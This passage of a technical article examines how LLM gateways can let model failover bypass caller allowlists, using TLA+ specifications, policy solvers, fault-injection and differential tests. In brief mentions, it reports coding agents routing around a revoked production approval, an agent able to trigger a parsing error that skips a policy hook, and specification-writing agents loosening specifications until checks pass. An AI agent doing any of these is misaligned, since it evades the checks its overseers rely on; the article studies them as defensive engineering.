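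Finally, the code can treat a restriction as a grant, as the role check did with the key's list. This mistake is easy to make because an allowlist looks the same whether it is meant to add permissions or limit them, and the name `allowed_routes` fits either meaning.

Duplicated code made several of these mistakes more likely, because a developer can correct one copy and leave the other wrong. MCP had its own authentication code, separate from the rest of the gateway's. The forwarding code could read a Bedrock model's name, but the access check couldn't. Two checks interpreted a key's endpoint list differently.

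### Why checking each fallback doesn't help

LiteLLM's check on fallback models can't correct these faults, because it relies on the identity that the access check supplies. In model failover, a caller can reach something it isn't authorised to use. In the database case, the gateway treats the caller as the administrator and then correctly enforces the administrator's permissions. Since the administrator may use every model, every fallback passes the check.

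A request with an empty identity could also get past the router's fallback check. LiteLLM doesn't restrict fallbacks for requests without a caller's key, because the gateway sends some of these itself, for example to test whether a model is working. If a fault in the access check let an outsider's request reach the router without a key, the fallback check might not restrict that request either. CVE-2026-59822 exposed tools, not models, so it doesn't show that this has happened.

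The Bedrock fault is different because the gateway identifies the caller correctly but never compares the model with the caller's allowlist. A second check just before dispatch could help here, since the forwarding code has the model's name by then. However, that check would have to run on every request, including those without a fallback.

A single outage could also trigger both model failover and a fault in the access check. If a gateway's database and its main provider run in the same cloud region, both may go down together. A gateway with the old database setting would then treat callers without valid keys as administrators while sending requests to backup models. An operator who tested each kind of failure separately wouldn't see this combination.

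## How can a written specification reveal the gap?

A specification is a precise description of what a system may do, written separately from its code. A program can check every combination of failures the description allows, including ones an operator wouldn't think to test. The check doesn't need a running gateway or a real outage, so it can expose an unsafe fallback before anyone deploys it.

### Comparing the two rules by hand

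The simplest analysis needs only the allowlist and the failover rules. In the earlier example with models A to D, caller c may use A and B, and a request for A can fall back to B, then C, then D. To see whether failover can break the allowlist, take each allowed model and look for replacements that aren't allowed:

| Allowed model | Replacements | Replacements not on the allowlist |
|---|---|---|
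| A | B, C, D | C, D |
| B | none | none |

Failover can therefore bypass the allowlist if the gateway checks only the first choice. But the two lists don't show when the gateway makes its checks, and a gateway that checked every candidate before dispatch would be safe with the same lists. If the last column were empty, even a gateway that checked only the first choice would be safe until someone edited one of the lists.

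An operator with a few models and callers may need only this table. The table is not enough when permissions can change while a request waits, because the result then depends on the order of events.

### A specification of the four-model gateway

TLA+ is a language for describing how a system moves from one state to the next, where a state gives a value to every variable. *AgentRFC* (2026), a study of security in agent protocols, describes a TLA+ specification as consisting of a condition for the initial state, the steps the system may take, and invariants, which must hold in every reachable state. TLC, a model checker for TLA+, explores all the reachable states of a finite version of the system. If one of them breaks an invariant, TLC prints a counterexample, which is a shortest series of steps that leads to that state.

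This specification describes one request from c:

```
Auth  == [c |-> {"A", "B"}]
Chain == [A |-> <<"B", "C", "D">>, B |-> << >>,
          C |-> <<"D">>,           D |-> << >>]

Init ==
  /\ caller = "c"
  /\ candidate \in {"A", "B", "C", "D"}
  /\ rest = Chain[candidate]
  /\ up \in [{"A", "B", "C", "D"} -> BOOLEAN]
  /\ checked = FALSE
  /\ stage = "new"

Authorise ==
  /\ stage = "new"
  /\ IF candidate \in Auth[caller]
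     THEN checked' = TRUE  /\ stage' = "ready"
     ELSE checked' = FALSE /\ stage' = "denied"

Dispatch ==
  /\ stage = "ready" /\ checked
  /\ stage' = "sent"

Succeed ==
  /\ stage = "sent" /\ up[candidate]
  /\ stage' = "answered"

Fail ==
  /\ stage = "sent" /\ ~up[candidate]
  /\ stage' = "failed"

Advance ==
  /\ stage = "failed"
  /\ IF rest = << >>
     THEN stage' = "error"
     ELSE /\ candidate' = Head(rest)
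          /\ rest' = Tail(rest)
          /\ stage' = "ready"

Safe == stage = "sent" => candidate \in Auth[caller]
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `~` means "not", and a prime, as in `stage'`, marks a variable's value after the step. Here, a variable that a step doesn't mention keeps its value. Full TLA+ would require an extra line to state this.

`candidate` is the model the gateway is trying, `rest` holds the fallbacks it hasn't tried yet, and `up` records which models are healthy. `checked` becomes true when the caller passes the allowlist check. `Init` covers a request for any of the four models, with every combination of healthy and failed models. For simplicity, a model's health doesn't change during the request.

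The last line, `Safe`, is the invariant. Whenever the gateway has sent the request to a candidate, that candidate must be in the caller's authorised set.

### The counterexample

The invariant fails if c requests A while both A and B are down:

| State | Step just taken | Candidate | `checked` | `stage` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A | false | new |
| 2 | Authorise | A | true | ready |
| 3 | Dispatch | A | true | sent |
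| 4 | Fail | A | true | failed |
| 5 | Advance | B | true | ready |
| 6 | Dispatch | B | true | sent |
| 7 | Fail | B | true | failed |
| 8 | Advance | C | true | ready |
| 9 | Dispatch | C | true | sent |

State 9 breaks the invariant because the gateway has sent the request to C, and c may use only A and B. The successful check was for A, and `Advance` changed the candidate without resetting `checked`. `checked` was therefore still true, which met the condition for `Dispatch`.

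The invariant is designed to fail as soon as the gateway sends the request, whether or not C answers. In *Authority at Commit Time*, Salas (2026) treats sending restricted data across a trust boundary as an effect in its own right when nobody can undo the disclosure.

The specification has 243 reachable states, and six of them break the invariant. The gateway has sent the request to C in four of these and has gone on to D in the other two. TLC normally stops at the first violation, so the operator would see only the route to C. If the operator then added C to the allowlist, the next run would give a counterexample ending at D. Similarly, *AgentRFC* checks each of its 11 invariants in a separate run so that one violation doesn't hide another.

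### Repairing the rule

The simplest repair is to make `Advance` send each new candidate back for authorisation:

```
ELSE /\ candidate' = Head(rest)
     /\ rest' = Tail(rest)
     /\ checked' = FALSE
     /\ stage' = "new"
```

With A and B down, the request now reaches C, fails the check and is denied. The repaired specification has 232 reachable states, and none breaks the invariant, because a request can become ready only through `Authorise` and the candidate can't change between `Authorise` and `Dispatch`.

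Another repair is to filter the chain once. When `Authorise` checks A, it also removes C and D from `rest`, leaving only B. This version also satisfies the invariant, and the gateway consults the policy only once per request. As long as the policy stays the same, there is no reason to prefer the first repair.

### When the policy changes between attempts

To let the policy change, the specification replaces the fixed allowlist with a variable, `allowed`, that starts as {A, B}. It also adds a step, `Revoke`, in which an administrator can remove B at any moment.

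The invariant first needs a correction, because as written it would fail if the administrator revoked B while B was already working on a request, even though the gateway had done nothing wrong. `Dispatch` should instead record whether the candidate was allowed when the request was sent, and the invariant should require that recorded value to be true. Salas's protocol makes the same distinction. Once it has admitted an action, a later policy change doesn't invalidate that decision, and any cancellation is a new decision.

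Even with this correction, filtering the chain once is no longer enough:

| State | Step just taken | Candidate | Fallbacks left | `allowed` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A | B, C, D | A, B |
| 2 | Authorise and filter | A | B | A, B |
| 3 | Dispatch | A | B | A, B |
| 4 | Fail | A | B | A, B |
| 5 | Revoke | A | B | A |
| 6 | Advance | B | none | A |
| 7 | Dispatch | B | none | A |

The filtered list was correct in state 2 and out of date by state 5. Checking each candidate again would prevent this run, because B would fail its check after state 6.

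But that repair has a gap too. If c requests B directly, the gateway can authorise B, the administrator can revoke it, and the gateway can then send the request. This takes only three steps and no failure at all, so TLC would probably report it before any run that involves a fallback. To close the gap, the specification has to make the check part of `Dispatch`, so that nothing can happen between them:

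```
Dispatch ==
  /\ stage = "ready" /\ candidate \in allowed
  /\ stage' = "sent"
```

A single step in a specification can be harder to build than to write, because the policy and the gateway may run on different machines. In *CONTINUITY* (2026), a paper on combining security controls for agents, the component that carries out an action also rechecks the current policy. The prototype does this in one machine's memory, which the paper describes as a simplification.

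In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found 17 fixed security advisories for three agent products in which an approval didn't justify what the agent did. In five, the approval still applied after the facts behind it had changed, for example because a script was rewritten. In the other 12, nothing had changed, and the approval had never covered the action. The second group is closer to ordinary failover, where a check for A lets the gateway use C.

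Santos-Grueiro also describes a mistake that a gateway could make even if it rechecked everything. Suppose one approval is live but covers version 7 of a support ticket, while another covers the current version, 8, but has been revoked. A program that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version will find both, although no live approval covers version 8. He proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that requiring a single approval to pass every test prevents this, provided the services that issue approvals are honest. A gateway must therefore check permission, provider, region and account for the same candidate.

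Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, tested what happens when authority changes before a retry. In their example, an agent sends a refund, the confirmation gets lost, and the person behind the request loses permission before the agent resumes. They ran 336 scripted histories, covering 14 sequences of events, three kinds of provider and four retry policies on two workflow systems. Both systems gave the same results:

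| Retry policy | Histories passed, of 42 | Tasks correctly completed |
|---|---|---|
| Resend under the original permission | 30 | 15 |
| Recheck permission, then resend | 36 | 15 |
| Resend with the original request's label | 31 | 16 |
| Look up what happened, never resend | 42 | 21 |

Rechecking permission cut the failures from 12 to six. The policy was still unsafe because the remaining six were authorised retries that paid the refund twice. A specification with only an authorisation invariant would miss these duplicate payments. The same project produced the policies, the simulated provider and the scoring program, and every history involved one kind of refund, so the numbers don't indicate how often these failures happen in practice.

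### Will a permitted request still get an answer?

A gateway that rejects every request never breaks the authorisation invariant. The specification therefore needs a second property: if a permitted candidate is healthy, the request eventually gets an answer. In TLA+,

```
(stage = "new" /\ Available) ~> (stage = "answered")
```

where `Available` means that the current candidate or one of the remaining fallbacks is both healthy and allowed, and `~>` means "eventually leads to".

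"Candidate" has to mean a model in the request's own chain. A request for B has no fallbacks, so it fails if B is down, even when A is healthy and c is allowed to use it. A property requiring an answer whenever any allowed model is healthy would be false in this example, and TLC would report the violation.

With a fixed policy, the first repair satisfies the availability property only because A's fallback list puts B ahead of C. If C came first and A failed, the gateway would deny C and end the request, even though B was healthy and allowed. The authorisation invariant would still hold, so only the availability property would expose the mistake. The fix is to skip a forbidden fallback instead of ending the request, as LiteLLM does with an administrator's list.

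A cap on fallbacks could bring the problem back. If the cap is one and a skipped candidate counts towards it, the gateway skips C and gives up before trying B. The specification can settle such details before anyone writes the code.

The property also depends on some assumptions:

- The gateway must keep working. TLA+ allows a system to do nothing forever, so the specification needs a fairness condition, which requires a step that stays possible to happen eventually. Without one, TLC would report a run in which the gateway simply stops.
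- The healthy candidate must stay healthy. If health can change, B might be down at the one moment the gateway tries it.
- The candidate must stay allowed, and the gateway must be able to find that out. In Salas's protocol, work pauses when the service that decides on permission is unavailable, because a local guess could be wrong.

Published specifications often test a weaker property, that good outcomes remain possible. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) specifies a calendar agent in Alloy, another language for such checks. Without safety rules, the search quickly found runs in which the agent emailed private details to a colleague. With the rules it found none, and the agent could still move a meeting and notify the participants. *RECEIPT* (2026) specifies how agents learn the results of commands they have run. Five of its seven safety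 properties failed without the paper's rules. None failed with them, and the agent could still reply to a running program or interrupt it. These results show that a safe run exists, but not that every permitted request gets an answer.

An agent that is refused one route can still continue its work if another is permitted. Santos-Grueiro asked coding agents to publish a release and revoked the approval for production without telling them. A service that checked only the state of the files accepted all 12 unauthorised releases. A service that checked current approval accepted none, and in 11 of 12 cases the agent then published to a test environment that had its own approval. The instructions had named that environment as a fallback, which presumably made the agents more likely to use it.

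### OpenClaw's security specifications

OpenClaw has TLA+ specifications for some of its riskiest features. Its *Formal verification (security models)* lists 18 runs that should pass and 17 that should fail. Each run that should fail uses a version of a specification with a realistic bug added deliberately.

| Area | Main claim | Passing runs | Broken runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway exposure | A password or token keeps out unauthenticated attackers when other machines can connect | 2 | 1 |
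| Commands on connected devices | A command needs a place on an allowlist and, if configured, a live approval that works only once | 2 | 2 |
| Pairing for direct messages | Requests expire, stay under a cap and don't create duplicates, even when they overlap | 6 | 6 |
| Incoming messages | Unauthorised commands can't get around the rule that group messages must mention the agent, and the program doesn't process a resent message twice | 5 | 5 |
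| Message routing | Different people's direct messages stay in separate sessions unless someone configures them to share | 3 | 3 |

Checking a broken specification tests the invariant. If the invariant is so weak that nothing can violate it, the broken specification passes along with the correct one, and the developer learns that something is wrong.

None of the claims covers model failover or the model allowlist. "Routing" in this suite means assigning chat messages to sessions, and the one claim about a fallback is about which identifier to use when an incoming message lacks one. The suite therefore provides no evidence about whether OpenClaw's fallbacks stay within a policy. OpenClaw deliberately exempts configured fallbacks from the allowlist, so an invariant like `Safe` would fail there. A specification could still check a narrower rule, for example that OpenClaw never substitutes another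 model when a user has chosen an exact one.

One of the pairing claims shows that overlapping requests can exceed a cap unless the program checks and updates the count in one step. The LiteLLM gateway has the same weakness because its budget check reads the spending total without reserving money.

Nobody outside the project can currently rerun the suite. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Formal verification* page reported that the repository with the specifications had become unreachable, and the current version has removed the instructions for reproducing the results. A surviving copy of the repository's introduction (vignesh07, *clawdbot-formal-models*) describes the suite as a way to catch security bugs that return when the code changes. That requires someone to keep running the suite, which OpenClaw doesn't yet do automatically when its code changes.

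### HELM's guardian pipeline

HELM is open-source software that decides whether an agent's action may go ahead. Its guardian pipeline puts each action through six gates, which cover an emergency freeze, context, identity, outgoing traffic, threats and delegated authority. In the TLA+ specification, each gate can be pending, pass, deny or return an error. Mindburn describes four invariants:

- If any gate has an error, the verdict isn't "allow".
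- If any gate is still pending, the verdict isn't "allow".
- If the verdict is "allow", every gate has passed.
- If a freeze is in force, the verdict isn't "allow".

The third invariant implies the first two, since a gate that has passed is neither pending nor in error. Separate invariants are still useful because a developer can see from the name of the one that fails what kind of mistake to look for.

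In April 2026, TLC checked the pipeline for up to three actions in a row and found no violation. It reached a search depth of 14 and generated 171,825 states, of which only 32,775 were distinct because different orders of events often lead to the same state. Six gates with four possible values each give 4,096 combinations, so even a small design has more cases than anyone would test by hand.

These invariants rule out one kind of mistake behind LiteLLM's access-check faults, in which the code treated an error as success. They wouldn't catch the failover gap, because the specification ends with a verdict and has no step that sends the action. A gateway could get a correct "allow" for model A, replace A with C and send the request without violating any of the four invariants. Mindburn lists other things the result doesn't cover, including the production code, mistakes in the policy and whether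 requests eventually get through.

### The closest published analysis of failover

No one appears to have published a formal analysis of this exact gap in a gateway that people already use. Wang and Tian come closest, with a new gateway designed to prevent it.

The operator and the client each write a contract containing the lists of routes and permitted moves described earlier, plus a maximum number of attempts. The gateway does only what both contracts allow, so both must permit a move from one route to another after that kind of failure. If the operator permits a fallback to C but the client's contract doesn't list C, the gateway can't fall back to C.

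Wang and Tian then prove that the whole history of attempts follows the contract at every moment, a property they call the authorized-prefix invariant. An empty history is valid. The first attempt must come from the list of permitted starting routes, and each later attempt must be a move that the previous failure permits, so a valid history stays valid after each new attempt.

This is stricter than `Safe`, which checks only the current candidate. Suppose the contract requires the gateway to start at A and permits B only after a temporary failure. A timeout at A followed by an answer from B is valid. Starting at B, or moving to B after a permanent error at A, breaks the contract even though B is on the allowlist.

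The proof was worked out by hand, and no program has checked it. It does not cover availability, and it applies to the design only if every retry and redirect counts as an attempt. Wang and Tian tested fallback only with simulated provider responses, because each contract had a single route when they ran their prototype with a live provider.

### Comparing policies with a solver

A model checker explores sequences of events. Another kind of program, called a solver, can compare two policies across every possible request. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses one for Cedar, its open-source language for writing access policies.

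As AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* explains, a compiler turns each policy into a formula that describes the requests it allows. To compare an old policy with a new one, a solver looks for a request that one allows and the other doesn't. If no such request exists, the policies are equivalent. Otherwise, the new policy is more permissive than the old one, less permissive, or incomparable with it because each allows a request the other forbids.

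AWS applies this to agents in AgentCore, a service whose gateway sits between agents and their tools. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in which an agent may apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 items, unless they include a limited-edition product. Someone changes the exception so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The added condition narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the change looks like a tighter rule. The analysis labels the new policy "More permissive".

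Such an analysis is reliable only if the translation into formulas is correct. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proved in Lean that Cedar's translation is correct for five kinds of analysis, including whether one policy implies another. Assuming the solver works correctly, any counterexample the analysis finds is real, and if it finds none, none exists. In a demonstration on eight sample applications, the solver typically answered a query in less than 40 milliseconds and found possible mistakes in three of the applications.

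An operator could use the same method for failover. One policy would allow c to use A and B, and a second would allow every model that c's requests can reach. If the second policy allows a model that the first doesn't, the solver returns an example, here C or D. This automates the manual comparison and could cover thousands of callers.

But someone has to derive the second policy from the router's configuration, because Cedar policies don't contain fallback lists. If an administrator adds C as a fallback for A without changing the access policy, comparing the old and new access policies will correctly show that they are equivalent. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that Cedar is also stateless, which suits single requests but not workflows that depend on the order of actions. A Cedar policy can decide whether c may use C, but it can't by itself ensure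 that the gateway checks the policy again after A fails.

The two methods therefore find different mistakes. The solver covers an unlimited number of possible requests, such as orders of any size, but checks only one decision at a time. TLC can follow a request through several failures, but only in a finite version of the gateway.

### What a passing check can miss

A specification may be too small to show the problem. If the four-model specification allowed only one failure per request, the gateway would never get past B, and the faulty version would pass. A specification with a single request also can't show two fallbacks spending the same budget. Mindburn's limit of three actions and the example's limit of four models are similar bounds, so checking would miss a violation that needs more actions or models.

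A specification may also leave out a component. The example has no circuit breaker like Salesforce's. Modeling one would need a separate step that changes the candidate and sends the request without going through `Dispatch`. *CONTINUITY* includes a deliberate fault of this type. When its prototype leaves one path unchecked, an action on that path goes through, even though every check on the normal path still works. The paper advises reviewers to look at every way an agent can produce an effect, including recovery paths, instead of relying on a list of registered tools.

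The specification includes other components but oversimplifies them. In the example, a model is either up or down, regardless of what the gateway does. *ContinuityBench* warns that a retry loop that works well with a large provider can overload a backup with a low rate limit. The gateway can then cause the backup to fail, which moves the request further down the chain than a fixed `up` variable would suggest. Also, if `candidate` stands for a LiteLLM model group, the specification can't detect a switch between two models in the group because they share a name.

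The most serious mistakes are in the invariant, because the checker then tests the wrong property. For example, `Safe` is too strict if the operator has deliberately approved C as a backup for A, and the checker will report a false violation. Separate sets for starting models and fallbacks, as Wang and Tian use, fix this.

An invariant can also be too weak. If `Safe` applied only to requests with the stage "answered", a gateway could send a prompt to C, discard the reply and still pass. LiteLLM's old database setting, which treated an unknown caller as the administrator during an outage, suggests another example. If the specification did the same by changing `caller` to the administrator, every model would be in `Auth[caller]`, and `Safe` would hold while an outsider used the whole gateway. A second variable that records the original sender and never changes would expose the fault.

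A solver's generic checks can find a policy that contradicts itself or allows everything, but they miss an allowlist that includes C by mistake, because that list is consistent. *AutoCedar* (2026), a system that uses AI to write Cedar policies, checks them against requirements that someone has reviewed and links each check to the sentence it came from. An auditor can then judge whether the sentence is right, which is easier than reading a formula.

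AI can also write the specification, which makes the review more important. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) notes that a specification with correct syntax can still describe the wrong behaviour, for example if it lacks a fairness condition or a condition is too weak. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety methods for agents, reports that on one benchmark only 25% to 34% of AI translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That language was not TLA+, and newer models may do better. But a wrong translation can still pass every check, so someone who knows the policy should read at least the invariants, which are usually the shortest part of the specification.

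## How is running code tested against its policy?

Someone has to test the gateway's code with the settings it will run with, because the code may not follow even a correct specification. The repaired specification of the four-model gateway checks every candidate before dispatch, but a programmer could still leave that check out of the code that handles one kind of error, or an administrator could turn it off. TLC would report no violation in either case, because it explores only the specification.

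### Forcing a failure to see who answers

The counterexample from the specification also works as a fault injection test. The tester gives a caller permission for A and B, makes both fail, sends a request for A, and checks whether C receives it.

*ContinuityBench* injects a timeout, a server error or a rate limit at a chosen turn of a conversation. It fixes the schedule of failures in advance, so two versions of a proxy can be tested against the same failures. The benchmark measures whether the replacement model receives the earlier conversation. It doesn't check whether the caller is allowed to use that model, but the same method can be used to test that.

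LiteLLM's test flag, `mock_testing_fallbacks`, now works only when a test calls LiteLLM's router directly, without a caller's key. So it can show that fallbacks run in the right order, but not that the gateway checks permission for them. LiteLLM advises testing the whole gateway by making the first model unavailable in a test environment and sending an ordinary request.

A different kind of failure triggers each of LiteLLM's three fallback lists. To test the long-prompt list, an operator can lower a test deployment's prompt limit to ten tokens, so that almost any prompt is too long.

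A tester can make these failures repeatable by replacing each provider with a stub, a small server that returns whatever error the test needs. The errors have to match the real provider's format, or the gateway may misclassify them.

Stubs also record the requests they receive, which the reply to the caller may not show. LiteLLM uses a response header to identify the deployment that answered and counts fallbacks in its spending log, but these are the gateway's own records. If a gateway sent a prompt to C and discarded the reply, only C's stub would provide independent evidence that the prompt was sent.

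### A small test matrix

In this example, caller c may use A and B, and a second caller may use all four models. When a model is down or a prompt is too long for it, the operator wants the request to follow the chain from A to B, C and D, skipping any model the caller may not use. B has no fallbacks of its own. Refusals go back to the caller.

The table gives the expected results when A and B both fail in the way shown and C and D work:

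| Caller | First choice | Outage | Prompt too long | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c (A and B only) | A | A's error | A's error | A's refusal |
| c (A and B only) | B | B's error | B's error | B's refusal |
| c (A and B only) | C | denied | denied | denied |
| c (A and B only) | D | denied | denied | denied |
| All four models | A | C answers | C answers | A's refusal |
| All four models | B | B's error | B's error | B's refusal |
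| All four models | C | C answers | C answers | C answers |
| All four models | D | D answers | D answers | D answers |

Two callers, four first choices and three kinds of failure make 24 cases. A gateway that checks only the first choice gets two of them wrong, when caller c asks for A and either an outage or a long prompt sends the request to C. An operator who made only A fail would see B answer both callers and find nothing wrong.

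Taking C down as well shows whether the request can reach D. Running the matrix with A down, then A and B, then A, B and C gives 72 cases. If each model can independently work or fail in any of the three ways, there are 4⁴ = 256 combinations of model states and 2,048 cases. A script could run these against stubs and compare the results with those calculated from the specification.

The unrestricted caller is a control. A gateway with failover switched off would pass every case for c, and the problem would show only when the unrestricted caller got no answers from C. The test should also check for the exact error, which LiteLLM's early test of client fallbacks didn't do.

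On LiteLLM, the refusal column would also show whether an empty content-policy list is enough to stop fallbacks after refusals.

### Failures that a simple matrix misses

The order of the cases can affect the results. After repeated failures, LiteLLM temporarily stops using a deployment, for 30 seconds in one sample configuration. Later requests may skip A, as they do with Salesforce's circuit breaker. A tester should run the matrix with pauses between cases, then again without them, because the two runs may follow different code paths.

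A gateway can also behave differently when it handles requests simultaneously rather than one at a time. *ContinuityBench* ran 100 conversations at once and found that parallel failovers corrupted data that the proxy shared between them. If a gateway kept the caller's identity in shared data, a similar fault could make it check one caller's fallback against another caller's allowlist. Running the restricted and unrestricted callers at the same time would test for this.

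A test can change permissions during failover by having A's stub hold back its error until an administrator has revoked B. The gateway should then skip B. It is much harder to revoke B in the brief interval between B's own check and its dispatch, so a specification is better for finding a fault in that interval.

The matrix should also cover every endpoint. In April 2026, Sunsilkk reported in */rerank does not apply Virtual Key fallback chain (Fallbacks=None)* that when a request to LiteLLM 1.83.3's document-ranking endpoint was forced to fail, the gateway ignored the fallback list on the caller's key and returned an error. That doesn't give anyone extra access, but it shows that test results from the chat endpoint may not hold for the others.

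### Sending the same case through every entry point

Differential testing gives the same input to systems that should behave alike and compares the results. The person who reported LiteLLM's Bedrock fault did this on a small scale by using one restricted key to request the same model through several endpoints.

Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested running code against its policy more systematically, using Oathpost, a system Shaw built to control agents' tool calls. Oathpost can check a call in four places: a wrapper inside the agent's program, a gateway in front of MCP tools, a proxy on the network, or a hook that a coding agent runs before each call. All four use the same decision service, so they should produce the same result.

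The test used 180 cases from Oathpost's own test suite and 1,360 that a program generated by combining policy rules with awkward inputs, such as extreme numbers, look-alike letters and unusual spellings of network addresses. The generated cases had no expected answer, only the requirement that the entry points agree. The wrapper could evaluate all 1,540 and served as the baseline:

| Entry point | Cases compared with the wrapper | Cases it couldn't carry | Cases with no decision |
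|---|---|---|---|
| MCP gateway | 345 | 1,195 | 0 |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 367 | 0 |
| Coding-agent hook | 347 | 1,188 | 5 |

All 1,865 comparisons agreed. An entry point couldn't be used to test a case if its requests had no field for some of the case's information, such as a credential's expiry time. Most of the gaps in coverage for the MCP gateway and the hook came from how Shaw's test software used them, so another test setup could cover more cases.

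The five cases without a decision exposed a fault in the hook. It measured the size of each call before requesting a decision, and the measuring code couldn't handle very large whole numbers. The hook treated the resulting error as an oversized call and never checked the call against the policy. If the session was set to fail closed, the hook refused the call without recording a decision. Under the default setting, it returned no decision, and the coding agent's own permission rules determined whether the call ran. Because an agent chooses its own arguments, one acting on an attacker's instructions could trigger the error deliberately. Shaw tested the hook alone, without a real coding agent.

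The hand-written cases missed the fault because none contained such a number. An earlier check of large numbers covered only the wrapper and the proxy. People who write cases by hand usually think about the policy's rules, but here the policy was correct and the mistake was in a step that ran before it.

Shaw also found that tests need to compare the recorded requests as well as the decisions. When the test software deliberately removed the arguments from calls, comparing decisions caught only 120 of 217 cases. The other 97 were visible only in the recorded requests, because the missing argument didn't affect the decision. A gateway could similarly lose a request's region and still pick an acceptable model, until someone adds a rule about regions. Comparing the requests that the stubs receive would catch this early.

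Differential testing can't detect an error that every path shares. Oathpost's decision service runs two policy engines and refuses to decide if they disagree about which rules a call breaks. Shaw made small changes to the engines' code, and five changes to shared code altered both engines in the same way. Only test cases with a written expected answer caught those five. In an older LiteLLM release, the general and long-prompt fallback lists could both lead to a forbidden model, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

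A more useful test for failover compares a fallback with a direct request. If the gateway denies c's direct request for model C, it should also refuse to use C for c when model A fails. LiteLLM now promises this. A gateway that permits some models only as fallbacks needs a different test, based on its list of approved fallbacks.

Shaw built the system, the tests and most of the deliberate faults, so the results may not apply to other products. The results are still a good reason to generate odd inputs, especially for code that runs before the access check.

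### Auditing code against a checklist

An auditor can find an error shared by several programs by comparing their code with a written requirement. *SPECA* (Kamba and Sannai, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to turn a specification into a checklist. The system finds the code in each program that should meet each requirement, then looks for violations. When one program fails a check, the system looks for the same mistake in the others.

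They tried it in a security contest for Fusaka, an upgrade to the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum suits this method because several teams have written their own software, called clients, to the same specification. The contest covered 11 clients.

The organisers accepted 17 of SPECA's 54 submissions, and 13 of those came from looking for one client's mistake in the others. Of the 17 accepted, 16 were rated informational, meaning that the developers adopted a change without a direct security effect, and one was rated low severity. SPECA missed all seven of the contest's high- and medium-severity issues. Four depended on details or unstated assumptions in the specification, two on timing, and one on an outside library.

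A mistaken threat model caused 21 of the 37 rejected submissions. Ethereum's software has an execution layer and a consensus layer. SPECA assumed that messages from the execution layer might be malicious, but the contest's rules treated that layer as trusted, so better code analysis wouldn't have prevented these errors.

Kamba and Sannai then added a step that writes down which components to trust before the audit starts. In a rerun on the six consensus-layer clients, the new version found three of 11 known issues, including two of the three high-severity ones. They designed the new version after studying the first version's failures in the same contest, so it may do worse elsewhere. The rerun also did not measure how many false alarms it raised.

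A single gateway often has to apply the same rule in many places, even though gateways don't share a common specification as Ethereum clients do. A requirement to check the allowlist before every dispatch covers LiteLLM's general, long-prompt, content-policy, default and budget fallbacks on every endpoint. Searching the code for other instances of the same mistake could also have helped LiteLLM with its key restrictions, where the first fix left other functions able to write the same list.

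An auditor of a gateway also has to know whether its policy trusts fallbacks that an administrator has configured. OpenClaw exempts these fallbacks on purpose, so an auditor who assumed otherwise would report intended behaviour as a vulnerability. If the auditor assumed that every gateway works like OpenClaw, they would miss a real vulnerability in a gateway whose policy doesn't allow the exemption.

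### Writing a specification from the code

The timing problems that SPECA missed are the kind a model checker handles well, but a model checker needs a specification that matches the code. Writing one for a large system has traditionally taken months. Language models can now do much of this work, though with some important weaknesses.

An article from SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems research, reports that its authors asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data in agreement. Claude produced a polished specification of Raft, the published method that etcd uses, but included little about how etcd's own code works.

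The same team built SysMoBench, a benchmark that tests how well models write specifications of 11 real systems. Leading models wrote nearly perfect syntax but averaged only about 46% on matching the systems' recorded behaviour and 41% on satisfying the required invariants. One specification of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, kept both the old and new votes when a server changed its vote, while the real program keeps only the new one.

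This tendency could hide the failover gap. A model trained on many texts about access control might specify the textbook design, with a check before every dispatch, even if the gateway's code lacks one. TLC would then correctly find no violation in the specification, but the specification would not match the code.

Newer systems do much better by repeatedly comparing the specification with the code. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses coding agents to write the specification and the invariants, then records what the real program does and checks that the specification allows it. When TLC finds a violation, the agents try to reproduce it in the program itself.

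Specula, using Claude Opus 4.8, scored 100% on SysMoBench's measures across five systems. The same model scored 81% without Specula and 82% with only the standard TLA+ tools. Across 48 systems, Specula found 249 bugs. Its developers reported 89 of them, and the systems' maintainers had confirmed 68. A typical check took less than four hours and cost $57, which many gateway developers could afford. None of the 48 systems was a model gateway, though many were databases and other distributed systems with complicated failure handling.

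The results also depend on the language model. In the five-system comparison, Specula found 62 bugs with Opus 4.8, ten with the weaker Sonnet 4.6 and none with Haiku 4.5. Sonnet also produced six false reproductions by forcing the program into states it couldn't normally reach.

Agents can also cheat by loosening the specification until it allows every recorded run. Specula counters this by checking the specification against its invariants too, since a specification that allows almost anything will usually break them. But as SIGOPS notes, recordings can't validate code that never ran during recording. A gateway's logs from a day without outages would contain no failovers, so the tester needs to inject faults to record them.

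Erdem (2026), in *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant*, gives a smaller example that resembles a revoked permission. A program using etcd can hold a lease, a temporary claim that it must keep renewing. After revoking the lease, the program could still read an older message confirming a renewal. Erdem gave a tool called attest four recordings and the code of a small test program, without saying what counted as correct. In a run that cost about 30 cents, the tool wrote an invariant, and the model checker TLC found a six-step counterexample that matched an open bug report.

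The bug report was newer than the language model's training data, so the model couldn't have memorised a fix. But Erdem had written the test program to reproduce the known bug, so the recordings already showed the problem. Erdem also notes that this is a single case and that a careful person could have caught the bug from the same recordings.

### Why the code can't supply the policy

A specification written from code can describe what a gateway does without showing what it should do. Specula cited code or comments as evidence for 87% of its invariants. When it found that MongoDB, a database, could be set to give up a standard guarantee for speed, it replaced the usual invariant with a weaker one. This was reasonable because MongoDB's developers had allowed this deliberately. But applied to an older LiteLLM release, the same reasoning might lead to the conclusion that configured fallbacks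 are meant to serve any caller, in which case the gateway would pass.

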